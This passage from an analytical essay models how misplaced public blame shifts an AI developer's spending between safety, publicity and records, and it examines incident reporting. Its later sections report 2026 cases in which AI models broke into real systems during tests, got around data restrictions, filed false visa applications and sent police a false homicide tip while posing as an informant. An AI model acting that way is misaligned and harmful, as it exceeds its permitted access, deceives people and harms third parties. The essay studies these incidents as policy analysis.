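The chemical code on pollution, for example, required "ongoing reduction" of waste but set no amount. King and Lenox point out that a company could meet this requirement by using less paper in its offices. Chief executives signed annual assessments of their own companies' progress. The association had expelled nobody for failing to comply, and one of its board members described its approach as soft, with no threat of punishment.

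Chemical companies had a harder time cooperating on safety than nuclear utilities did, and not simply because they were less serious. There were far more of them, which made it harder to watch everyone and easier for one company to leave the effort to others. They also competed on price, whereas regulation protected most utilities from competition, so a utility that spent more on safety was less likely to lose customers to one that spent less. Antitrust law limits how far competitors may punish each other for breaking a collective agreement, but the NRC could close a plant without raising antitrust problems.

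King and Lenox suggested that self-regulation needs informed outsiders who can impose penalties. The chemical industry later adopted half of this by requiring members, from 2005, to have independent auditors certify their management systems. Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna (2019), in *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs*, compared 821 plants before and after the change and found no discernible effect on emissions. Li, Khanna and Vidovic, in *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents*, found none on accidents at 1,136 facilities.

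By then there may have been little room left to reduce accidents. In their earlier paper, Li and colleagues found that members no longer had significantly fewer accidents than other companies between 1995 and 2010, perhaps because the rest of the industry had caught up. A certificate also differs from an INPO grade in what it covers, because an auditor can confirm that a company has a procedure for reducing waste without showing that the waste went down.

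### Chief executives dismissed in bad years

Boards of directors should be better than the public at separating luck from performance. They know the chief executive personally, can see internal records and can compare the company with its rivals. If every firm in an industry loses money because the price of oil has doubled, a board has no obvious reason to fire its chief executive.

Dirk Jenter and Fadi Kanaan (2015), in *CEO Turnover and Relative Performance Evaluation*, found that boards often dismiss chief executives after poor results that are shared across their industry. They studied 3,365 changes of chief executive between 1993 and 2009 and separated each company's results into a part shared with its industry and a part specific to the company. When an industry's performance fell from the 90th percentile to the 10th, the probability that a chief executive was forced out doubled. A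 fall in the whole stock market had a similar but weaker effect.

This looks like blind retrospection by people with excellent information, though a downturn can reveal weaknesses that good years hide, such as a chief executive's excessive borrowing. Poor results may also make it easier for an already dissatisfied board to act.

Most of these shocks were economic, and few if any resembled Bhopal. But the finding suggests that a chief executive can't count on a well-informed board for protection when a rival's accident hurts the industry.

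### When one AI system fails

For AI, the evidence on spillover comes from experiments rather than share prices. In *Algorithmic Transference*, Longoni, Cian and Kyung (2023) ran 13 preregistered studies with 3,724 participants on mistakes by government systems, such as those for benefits and law enforcement. Participants read about a mistake made by either an algorithm or a person. Those who read about an algorithm were more likely to conclude that others of its kind would also fail.

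Longoni and colleagues argue that people judge all algorithms by one because they see algorithms the way they see groups they don't belong to, whose members seem much alike. People know from experience that one official's carelessness is weak evidence about the next official, but they have no such experience of algorithms. The researchers say a general dislike of algorithms does not explain the effect.

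Distrust after a moral failure seems to spread in the same way. *The AI Double Standard* (2024) reports two experiments on whether one agent's immoral act changes people's view of its whole group. According to the summary in *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (2026), participants extended their distrust from one AI to all AI systems more strongly than from one human to other humans.

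*Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* describes another experiment, in which participants worked with several algorithms on different prediction tasks. When one algorithm performed badly, participants became less willing to use the other, unrelated ones. The researchers called this the "one bad apple" effect. This result is closer to a customer's decision than the others are, because participants had used the systems themselves and were deciding whether to keep using them.

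Some generalisation from one AI system to others is sensible, because models trained in similar ways can share flaws. Two towns may even use copies of the same model, whereas two officials in different towns have separate educations and habits.

The sensible amount is easy to calculate in a simple case. Suppose that 10 per cent of water-planning models have a certain serious flaw, and that a rival of Halden, the invented developer, has just discovered it in its own. Let s be the chance that the flaw came from something both models share, such as a faulty set of pump records. If they share it, Halden's model has the flaw too. If they don't, Halden's risk is the usual 10 per cent. The probability that Halden's model is flawed is then

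s + (1 − s) × 0.10.

If the models share nothing, the rival's failure leaves the figure at 10 per cent. If s is 0.3, the figure rises to 37 per cent, and a water company would be right to demand new tests before using the model again. The experiments show that people generalise more from an algorithm's failure than from a human's, but an algorithm's failure is often better evidence about other algorithms than a human's is about other humans. To show that people generalise too much, a study would have to compare their estimates with the true value of s.

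A water company can ask Halden where its pump records came from and roughly estimate the value. The residents usually can't, and they may stick to whatever figure they first formed after the rival's accident. People who know a system at first hand may judge better, since in the chemical industry's polls it was those who lived beside a plant who could tell one company from another.

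## How blame without fault changes spending on safety and on reputation

Halden can't control how people react to a rival's accident, but it can spend money to make its own incidents rarer or to make people blame it less when something goes wrong. Which is the better use of the money depends partly on how often people blame Halden for harm it did not cause.

### A model of the choice

Safety spending pays for tests, monitoring and repairs, which lower p, the chance that Halden causes an incident in a given year. Reputation spending pays for press officers, lobbyists and advertising, which reduce the blame for an incident but do not make one less likely. Let q be the yearly chance of an incident that Halden does not cause but would be blamed for, such as the farm waste in the reservoir.

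Halden's expected yearly cost is

C = (p + q) × m × L + s + r,

where L is what one incident costs Halden in blame, m is the share of that blame left after any reputation spending, s is safety spending and r is reputation spending. More safety spending lowers p, and more reputation spending lowers m.

If an extra dollar of safety spending lowers p by a small amount a, it saves Halden a × m × L. Misplaced blame does not change this return, which does not depend on q, because better tests prevent only the incidents Halden causes. If an extra dollar of reputation spending lowers m by b, it saves b × (p + q) × L, which grows with q because publicity softens the blame for every incident, whoever caused it.

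Misplaced blame can still reduce safety spending indirectly. If it leads Halden to buy publicity, each incident then costs Halden less, so preventing one is worth less.

In this invented example, blame for an incident costs Halden $100 million, and p is 10 per cent a year. A $4 million safety programme would halve p, and a $4 million publicity programme would cut all blame by a quarter. The table shows Halden's expected yearly cost in millions of dollars.

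| What Halden buys | If q is 0 | If q is 15% |
|---|---|---|
| Neither programme | 10 | 25 |
| Safety | 9 | 24 |
| Publicity | 11.5 | 22.75 |
| Both | 11.75 | 23 |

If q is 0, safety is the cheapest choice, because it saves $5 million and costs $4 million. If q is 15 per cent, safety still saves $5 million, but publicity saves a quarter of $25 million, or $6.25 million. Once Halden has paid for publicity, halving p would save only $3.75 million, less than the $4 million cost of the safety programme, so Halden buys publicity alone. Halden switches from safety to publicity when q passes 10 per cent.

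The choice saves Halden $1.25 million a year compared with spending on safety alone, but it doubles Halden's yearly chance of causing an incident from 5 to 10 per cent. If each incident does $100 million of harm to residents, they lose an extra $5 million a year on average. Presidents who gained votes from disaster relief but none from preparedness faced a similar temptation.

In this example, publicity displaces only precautions that save Halden between 1 and 1.33 times what they cost. If the safety programme cost $3 million, Halden would buy both programmes at a q of 15 per cent. Misplaced blame is therefore most likely to displace expensive precautions that barely pay for themselves. It could do more damage in a company that sets one fixed budget for safety and publicity, since any money for one then comes out of the other.

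Halden has another option. Suppose it could spend $4 million a year on complete records and independent investigation, which would remove 80 per cent of the blame for incidents it did not cause and none of the blame for incidents it did. With q at 15 per cent, the cost of misplaced blame falls from $15 million to $3 million. Safety and records together then cost

5 + 3 + 4 + 4 = $16 million,

the lowest of all the combinations. Records alone cost $17 million, records with publicity $17.75 million, and all three programmes $18 million.

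Records don't prevent incidents, so in that sense they are also reputation spending. But they reduce only misplaced blame, so Halden keeps its full incentive to prevent its own incidents. Records waste money if people rarely blame the developer by mistake. In the example, they pay for themselves only if q is above 5 per cent.

### Why strict liability need not make a company careless

The economist Steven Shavell showed in *Strict Liability versus Negligence* (1980) that a company which must pay for all the harm it causes, at fault or not, will take every precaution that costs less than the harm it prevents. If courts charged Halden $100 million for each incident it caused, the safety programme would cost $4 million and save the company $5 million, whether or not the remaining incidents were negligent.

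A negligence rule would lead to the same choice. Leaving out the programme would be negligent under Hand's formula, so Halden could either pay $4 million for it or pay an average of $10 million in damages. Shavell found that negligence and strict liability differ in how they affect the amount of business a company does. Under a negligence rule, a careful developer pays nothing for the incidents that still happen, so it can ignore them when deciding whether to sell to another fifty towns. Under strict liability, it has to take them into account because it pays for the harm they cause.

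Shavell's result means that blaming a careful developer for bad luck need not reduce safety, provided that its system caused the harm. The result does not cover blame for the farm waste, because strict liability applies only to a party that caused the harm.

Misplaced blame distorts Halden's choice only if it ignores who caused the harm and publicity can reduce it. Without the publicity programme, safety is the better choice in both columns of the table. Courts come closer to this situation than public opinion does, because a press campaign does not change the size of a victim's hospital bill.

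### Penalties that depend on luck

In *Moral Hazard and Observability* (1979), the economist Bengt Holmström studied how an owner should pay a manager whose effort the owner can't see. He concluded that pay should depend on a result only if the result carries information about effort. Tying pay to anything else exposes the manager to risk without giving any reason to work harder. Boards that dismiss chief executives after an industry-wide slump seem to ignore this principle.

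An illness caused by farm waste gives no information about Halden's tests, so penalising Halden for it does nothing to improve them. Such illnesses also make other penalties less accurate when people can't tell the incidents apart. A developer without the safety programme has twice as many incidents as one with it if q is 0, but only 1.25 times as many if q is 15 per cent (25 per cent a year against 20). If a resident thinks Halden is equally likely to have bought the programme or skipped it, an incident should raise their estimate of the probability that Halden skipped it to 67 per cent in the first case, but only to 56 per cent in the second.

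Holmström's principle favours judging a developer by the best evidence of its care, such as test records and near misses, as well as by its incidents. This appears to conflict with strict liability when a developer took every reasonable precaution and still caused harm. If an inquiry has established that Halden was careful, the principle implies that a penalty adds only risk. Strict liability would still make Halden pay, so that it considers the harm when deciding how widely to sell.

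Which argument matters more depends on who can bear the risk. A large developer or its insurer can afford an occasional $100 million payment, and making it pay avoids the need to work out how careful the developer was. The same payment could bankrupt a start-up.

### Safety work that also protects a reputation

In the model, safety spending does not reduce misplaced blame, which is probably too pessimistic. In one of the experiments on automated cars, a driver's effort to prevent harm was among the most important influences on blame. Residents who know that Halden tests its AI models thoroughly may be slower to suspect it when the water makes them ill.

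In the example, Halden's choice would change if the safety programme also removed even a small share of misplaced blame. If it removed 3 per cent, buying both programmes would cost $22.66 million, slightly less than publicity alone. If it removed 30 per cent, safety alone would be cheapest, at $19.5 million.

Safety work can protect a reputation only if people know about it, so a developer could favour work that is easy to announce. A public contest to find faults in the model is easier to publicise than a month spent correcting pump records, even if the records matter more. But some safety work also produces evidence. Engineers can use the logs that help them notice a model misbehaving to check later whether it misbehaved on a particular weekend, so Halden might get much of the benefit of the records programme for less than $4 million.

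### Developers that leave the market or cannot pay

Misplaced blame also raises the cost of staying in business. Suppose Halden earns $20 million a year from water companies before paying for incidents, safety or publicity. If q is 0, it buys the safety programme and keeps $11 million. If q is 15 per cent, it loses $2.75 million even with its cheapest choice, publicity, and will probably stop selling to water companies. With safety and records, it would keep $4 million and stay.

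Misplaced blame drives out careful developers as readily as careless ones, though society gains if the product that disappears is dangerous. The towns are worse off if the paper schedule that replaces Halden's model misses more pumps than the model did.

A company that can't pay for the harm it causes is a problem for strict liability too, as Shavell explained in *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986). If Halden's assets are worth $30 million, an incident can't cost it more than that. Halving p then saves at most 0.05 × $30 million, or $1.5 million a year, so the $4 million safety programme no longer pays for itself. Compulsory insurance can help, but only if the insurer charges careful developers less, as the nuclear utilities' insurer did.

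For a fragile company, misplaced blame can reduce the return on safety spending even if it cannot buy publicity. Suppose a small developer earns $20 million a year before safety costs, any incident would bankrupt it, and the interest rate is 5 per cent. The company is worth roughly its yearly earnings divided by the sum of the interest rate and its yearly chance of bankruptcy.

| | If q is 0 | If q is 15% |
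|---|---|---|
| Without the safety programme | 20 ÷ 0.15 = $133 million | 20 ÷ 0.30 = $67 million |
| With the safety programme | 16 ÷ 0.10 = $160 million | 16 ÷ 0.25 = $64 million |

The programme adds $27 million to the company's value if q is 0, but reduces it by about $3 million if q is 15 per cent. A developer that expects somebody else's accident to ruin it gains less from being careful because it has less future to protect. Misplaced blame therefore leaves the return on safety unchanged only for companies that can survive it.

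### Whether to report an incident

A developer often learns of an incident before anyone else and has to decide whether to report it. Suppose a developer finds that its model sent a false order to a supplier, and nobody outside the company has connected the order with it. Reporting this would cost the developer $20 million through bad publicity. If it says nothing, there is a 10 per cent chance that somebody finds out, and the concealment would then cost it $100 million. Silence therefore has an expected cost of $10 million, less than the cost of reporting, so a developer that considers only its own costs will keep quiet.

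Halden would report the incident if the chance of discovery rose above 20 per cent, the cost of a discovered concealment rose above $200 million, or the cost of reporting fell below $10 million. Misplaced blame can make silence more attractive by raising the cost of reporting. Cruise's staff had some reason to expect that reporters would treat any new fact as further proof that the company's robotaxi had started the crash.

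Good records have a similar drawback for a developer, because they can reveal incidents it did cause. Suppose people trace only half of Halden's own incidents back to it, and complete records would reveal the rest. If q is 5 per cent, Halden's cheapest choice is to buy nothing, which costs $10 million a year, while its cheapest choice with records costs $14 million. If q is 15 per cent, safety and records are again the cheapest combination. A developer will therefore keep good records voluntarily if people often blame it by mistake, but not if it usually escapes blame it deserves, which is when the public would learn most from them.

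### How developers respond to recorded incidents

AI developers rarely volunteer an account of what went wrong. *From Incidents to Insights* (Richards, Benn and Zilka, 2025) studied all 962 incidents in the AI Incident Database as of March 2025. The database's editors had tagged 163 news reports on 48 of the incidents as responses from those responsible, but only 5 of these reports were official statements that a developer or deployer had made unprompted.

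Many of the others recorded how victims, parents or lawmakers had reacted. Some quoted a company's answer to a journalist, in which the company often blamed somebody else. For example, after a sepsis prediction system made far more errors in a hospital than its developer had advertised, a spokesperson said customers could adjust it to their own practice. In the 5 official statements, companies promised to learn from the incident but gave little detail about what they had learned.

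Companies that were easy to identify did not respond more often. The same organisation had built and deployed the system in about 45 per cent of all incidents, but in only 33 per cent of those with a tagged response. Richards and colleagues also found tentative signs that companies respond more fully when they harm another organisation. Microsoft published a blog post after its chatbot Tay insulted people online, but opened a formal inquiry within a month when an incident harmed an organisation.

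This fits the idea that silence is usually cheaper, although the database is weak evidence. Volunteers build it mostly from English-language news and began tagging responses only in 2023, so they may have missed statements that companies published themselves. The study also does not sort developers by fault, so it can't show whether blameless ones respond more often.

It is also hard to say how large q is for AI developers. De Miguel Velázquez, Šćepanović and colleagues (2026), in *The Quiet Path from Seemingly Minor Design Errors to Workplace AI Incidents*, offer a rough guide to how often developers' choices contribute. They used a language model to find news reports of workplace incidents that probably happened because an AI system lacked a quality workers wanted, such as precision. They then asked 197 developers which qualities they would have given a system for the same tasks. In 74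 per cent of the tasks where a system had lacked such a quality, the developers' preferences also differed from the workers', so the design could explain the failure.

The study doesn't support treating the other 26 per cent as incidents that developers had not caused. Doing so would imply a q of about 3.5 per cent for a p of 10 per cent, well below the level at which Halden abandons safety. But a system that behaves in a way its designers did not want can still cause harm, and the developers in the survey had not built the systems in the news. Disagreeing with workers about what a system should be like is not negligence either.

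A developer also acts on its estimate of q. Managers who remember a few unfair headlines may overestimate q and so spend too much on publicity.

### Anthropic's disclosures in 2026

Anthropic has made a series of disclosures about incidents it was the first to know of. On 30 July the company reported that its models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during tests of their hacking ability. According to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026), a misunderstanding with an outside testing partner had left the tests connected to the internet. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* adds that the company had told its models they were in a simulation with no internet access.

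These incidents belong in p, because Anthropic's models carried out the attacks and its own arrangements helped make them possible. The company accepted much of this in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (31 August 2026), where it described a failure of operational security and said the models had been willing to do harm to complete a narrow task. It had paused outside hacking tests of unreleased models, and for several weeks it stopped using some of its riskier training exercises. It also built software to block a model that tries to escape a test, and asked its testing partners to check before every test that the connection is closed.

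OpenAI had also paused some work over safety concerns, according to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026). A pause delays a developer in a competitive market, so it is stronger evidence of a real change than a press statement. In the model, a developer spends more on safety when it is blamed for incidents it caused. The pauses are consistent with this prediction, but a company that had discovered a danger might also pause to fix it, whatever the public thought.

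Some of Anthropic's largest safety efforts began before the July incidents, so blame for those incidents can't explain them. In April it started moving roughly 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, and its product teams stopped work on most new features. It also froze changes to its training exercises for about a month, and found problems in more than 10 per cent of the exercises. A developer has reasons to invest in safety that the model leaves out, such as protecting its AI models from theft and keeping them from learning to cheat.

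The 150 engineers are the closest thing to a safety budget in the company's account, which includes neither their cost in dollars nor a publicity figure for comparison. Testing the model properly would require data on a developer's spending on safety and publicity before and after people blamed the developer for an incident it did not cause. Some spending would still be hard to classify, since a detailed incident report informs other engineers and also improves the company's image.

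### What happened after the October disclosure

On 9 October Anthropic disclosed more incidents, most of which it could probably have kept private for longer. *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes models that submitted sensitive forms on real websites, used a software flaw to run commands on a server, and got around restrictions on data. Some of the websites belonged to government agencies. The company called the real-world impact minimal.

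In one case, a small model had to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages, according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). On 18 July it sent Philadelphia's police a false tip about an unsolved murder. *AI Agent Sends Fake Unsolved Homicide Tip to Philadelphia Police* (2026) reports that it posed as someone with knowledge of the killing. According to CBS News' *Philadelphia police say website received "false homicide tip" from Anthropic AI* (2026), Anthropic told the police about the tip on 7 October, 81 days after the model sent it.

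Anthropic also told the State Department that a model had submitted 20 visa applications through the department's public website. The department had processed none of them, and an official said the model had not compromised its systems. *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate* (Curi, Caputo and Fried, 2026) reports that the White House's AI task force still called the activity "unauthorized and fraudulent". The task force said every AI company must immediately report incidents and repair any harm, and called this "not optional". *Trump AI directive sparks questions* (Gold, 2026) describes the order as a rare attempt by the administration to exert more power over AI companies.

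The response gave other developers reasons both to report incidents and to stay silent. Anthropic had disclosed incidents that did little damage, and it received national criticism and a demand to compensate anyone harmed. A rival might conclude that it is better to say nothing. But the task force also warned that it would not tolerate delayed notification, and a penalty for delay would make silence less attractive. Curi and colleagues point out that the statement did not specify what would happen to a company that failed to report.

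The task force's complaint about delay was partly fair. It said that Anthropic discovered the incidents in late September, so most of the 81 days passed before the company knew about the tip. But a careful developer that lets a model fill in forms on random websites would promptly check what the model had sent. After the disclosure, Anthropic stopped giving models live web access in its internal evaluations, according to *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026). That precaution addresses the cause directly, which publicity would not have done.

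Reporting an incident can also help people outside the company. Anthropic says it searched its records in July because OpenAI had disclosed an incident. OpenAI bore the bad publicity, while Anthropic and the owners of the systems Anthropic's models had attacked gained useful information. Companies that consider only how a report affects them will report too little, even if they predict those effects correctly.

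### Independent investigators

In the example, records and investigation make safety worthwhile again because they remove 80 per cent of misplaced blame. If they removed less than 35 per cent, publicity alone would still be Halden's cheapest choice. An investigation's findings therefore have to reach the right people soon enough to matter. The final report on the Tesla crash in Spring, Texas, took about 22 months. A finding that clears Halden after that long will not bring back water companies that cancelled in the first week. Preliminary findings within a month, like those on the crash in Katy, could do much more.

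People also have to believe the investigator. Quinn Emanuel examined Cruise's conduct thoroughly, but it was working for Cruise and Cruise's owner. The NTSB does not work for the companies it investigates and can publish findings that embarrass them. Richards and colleagues note that most incidents in the AI database have had no public investigation of this kind, so outsiders depend on the news.

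Anthropic asked METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, to review the hacking incidents. Infosecurity Magazine (2026) reports that Anthropic announced the agreement one day after the Financial Times revealed that Anthropic had withheld a new model from Britain's AI Security Institute. Anthropic had already written on 31 August that it planned to work with METR, so the timing is weak evidence that the review was a publicity exercise.

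The review uncovered another incident before METR had published anything. While compiling material for it, Anthropic found a batch of transcripts that its first search had missed, according to SecurityWeek. They showed a fourth break-in, from January, by an early version of a different model. An investigator that requires a company to hand over complete records can therefore expose incidents the company had overlooked. This makes a developer more likely to bear the consequences of incidents it causes, which increases the benefit it gets from spending on safety.

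### Preserved logs

A developer can search only the records it has kept. Anthropic's first search covered about 141,000 test runs, and its later search covered 481 million transcripts. If it had deleted the older transcripts, the January break-in might have gone undiscovered.

Logs can count against a company as well as clear it. Anthropic could have blamed the July attacks on its testing partner's mistake, since the models had been told that they were in a simulation. But Anthropic edited a transcript to make it clearer that the systems were real, and its model still attacked them. It published the transcript so that others could do their own analysis. Publishing it weakened the company's best excuse but made its statements about the incidents easier to believe.

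A developer's logs are rarely enough to show who caused an incident. If a manager at the water company cancelled the visit to the pump, Halden's logs would show that the model had recommended the visit, but only the water company's records would show the cancellation. If farm waste was the cause, tests of the reservoir would matter more than either set of records. A rule about logs therefore has to cover deployers too. It should also limit how long companies keep users' private conversations.

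Someone other than the developer should also hold a copy of the logs. A company that holds the only copy can release the logs that clear it and withhold the rest, and people who know this will discount whatever it releases. Halden would then pay for the records programme without getting the 80 per cent reduction in blame.

### Protection for those who report

American aviation offers a model for protected reporting. Since 1976 pilots and air traffic controllers have been able to report their own mistakes in confidence to NASA rather than to the FAA, which enforces aviation rules. The FAA normally waives the penalty for an unintentional violation if the person reports it to NASA within ten days. The waiver does not cover accidents or crimes.

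A similar scheme for AI would lower the cost of reporting. In the example of the false order, Halden would report if protection cut that cost from $20 million to less than $10 million. Investigators could then warn other developers without naming Halden. Protecting individual employees would also make concealed incidents more likely to be discovered, since a company can't count on keeping an incident secret if any of its engineers can safely report it.

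Too much protection would weaken the reason to prevent incidents. If reporting an incident that Halden had caused halved the blame for it, the safety programme would save $2.5 million instead of $5 million and would no longer be worth $4 million. Protection therefore works best for near misses and incidents that do little harm, because the developer would receive little blame for them anyway and others can learn a great deal from them. It should not cancel compensation for victims or excuse negligence that an investigator discovers independently.

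A company with a duty to report incidents can avoid having any to report by not looking for them. The White House's order requires developers to disclose incidents immediately, but the task force's statement does not require them to search their logs. A developer that never checks what its models did on other people's websites could comply with the order more easily than one that scans millions of transcripts. A better rule would require developers to keep and search their logs, and would punish failing to search more heavily than reporting a finding late.
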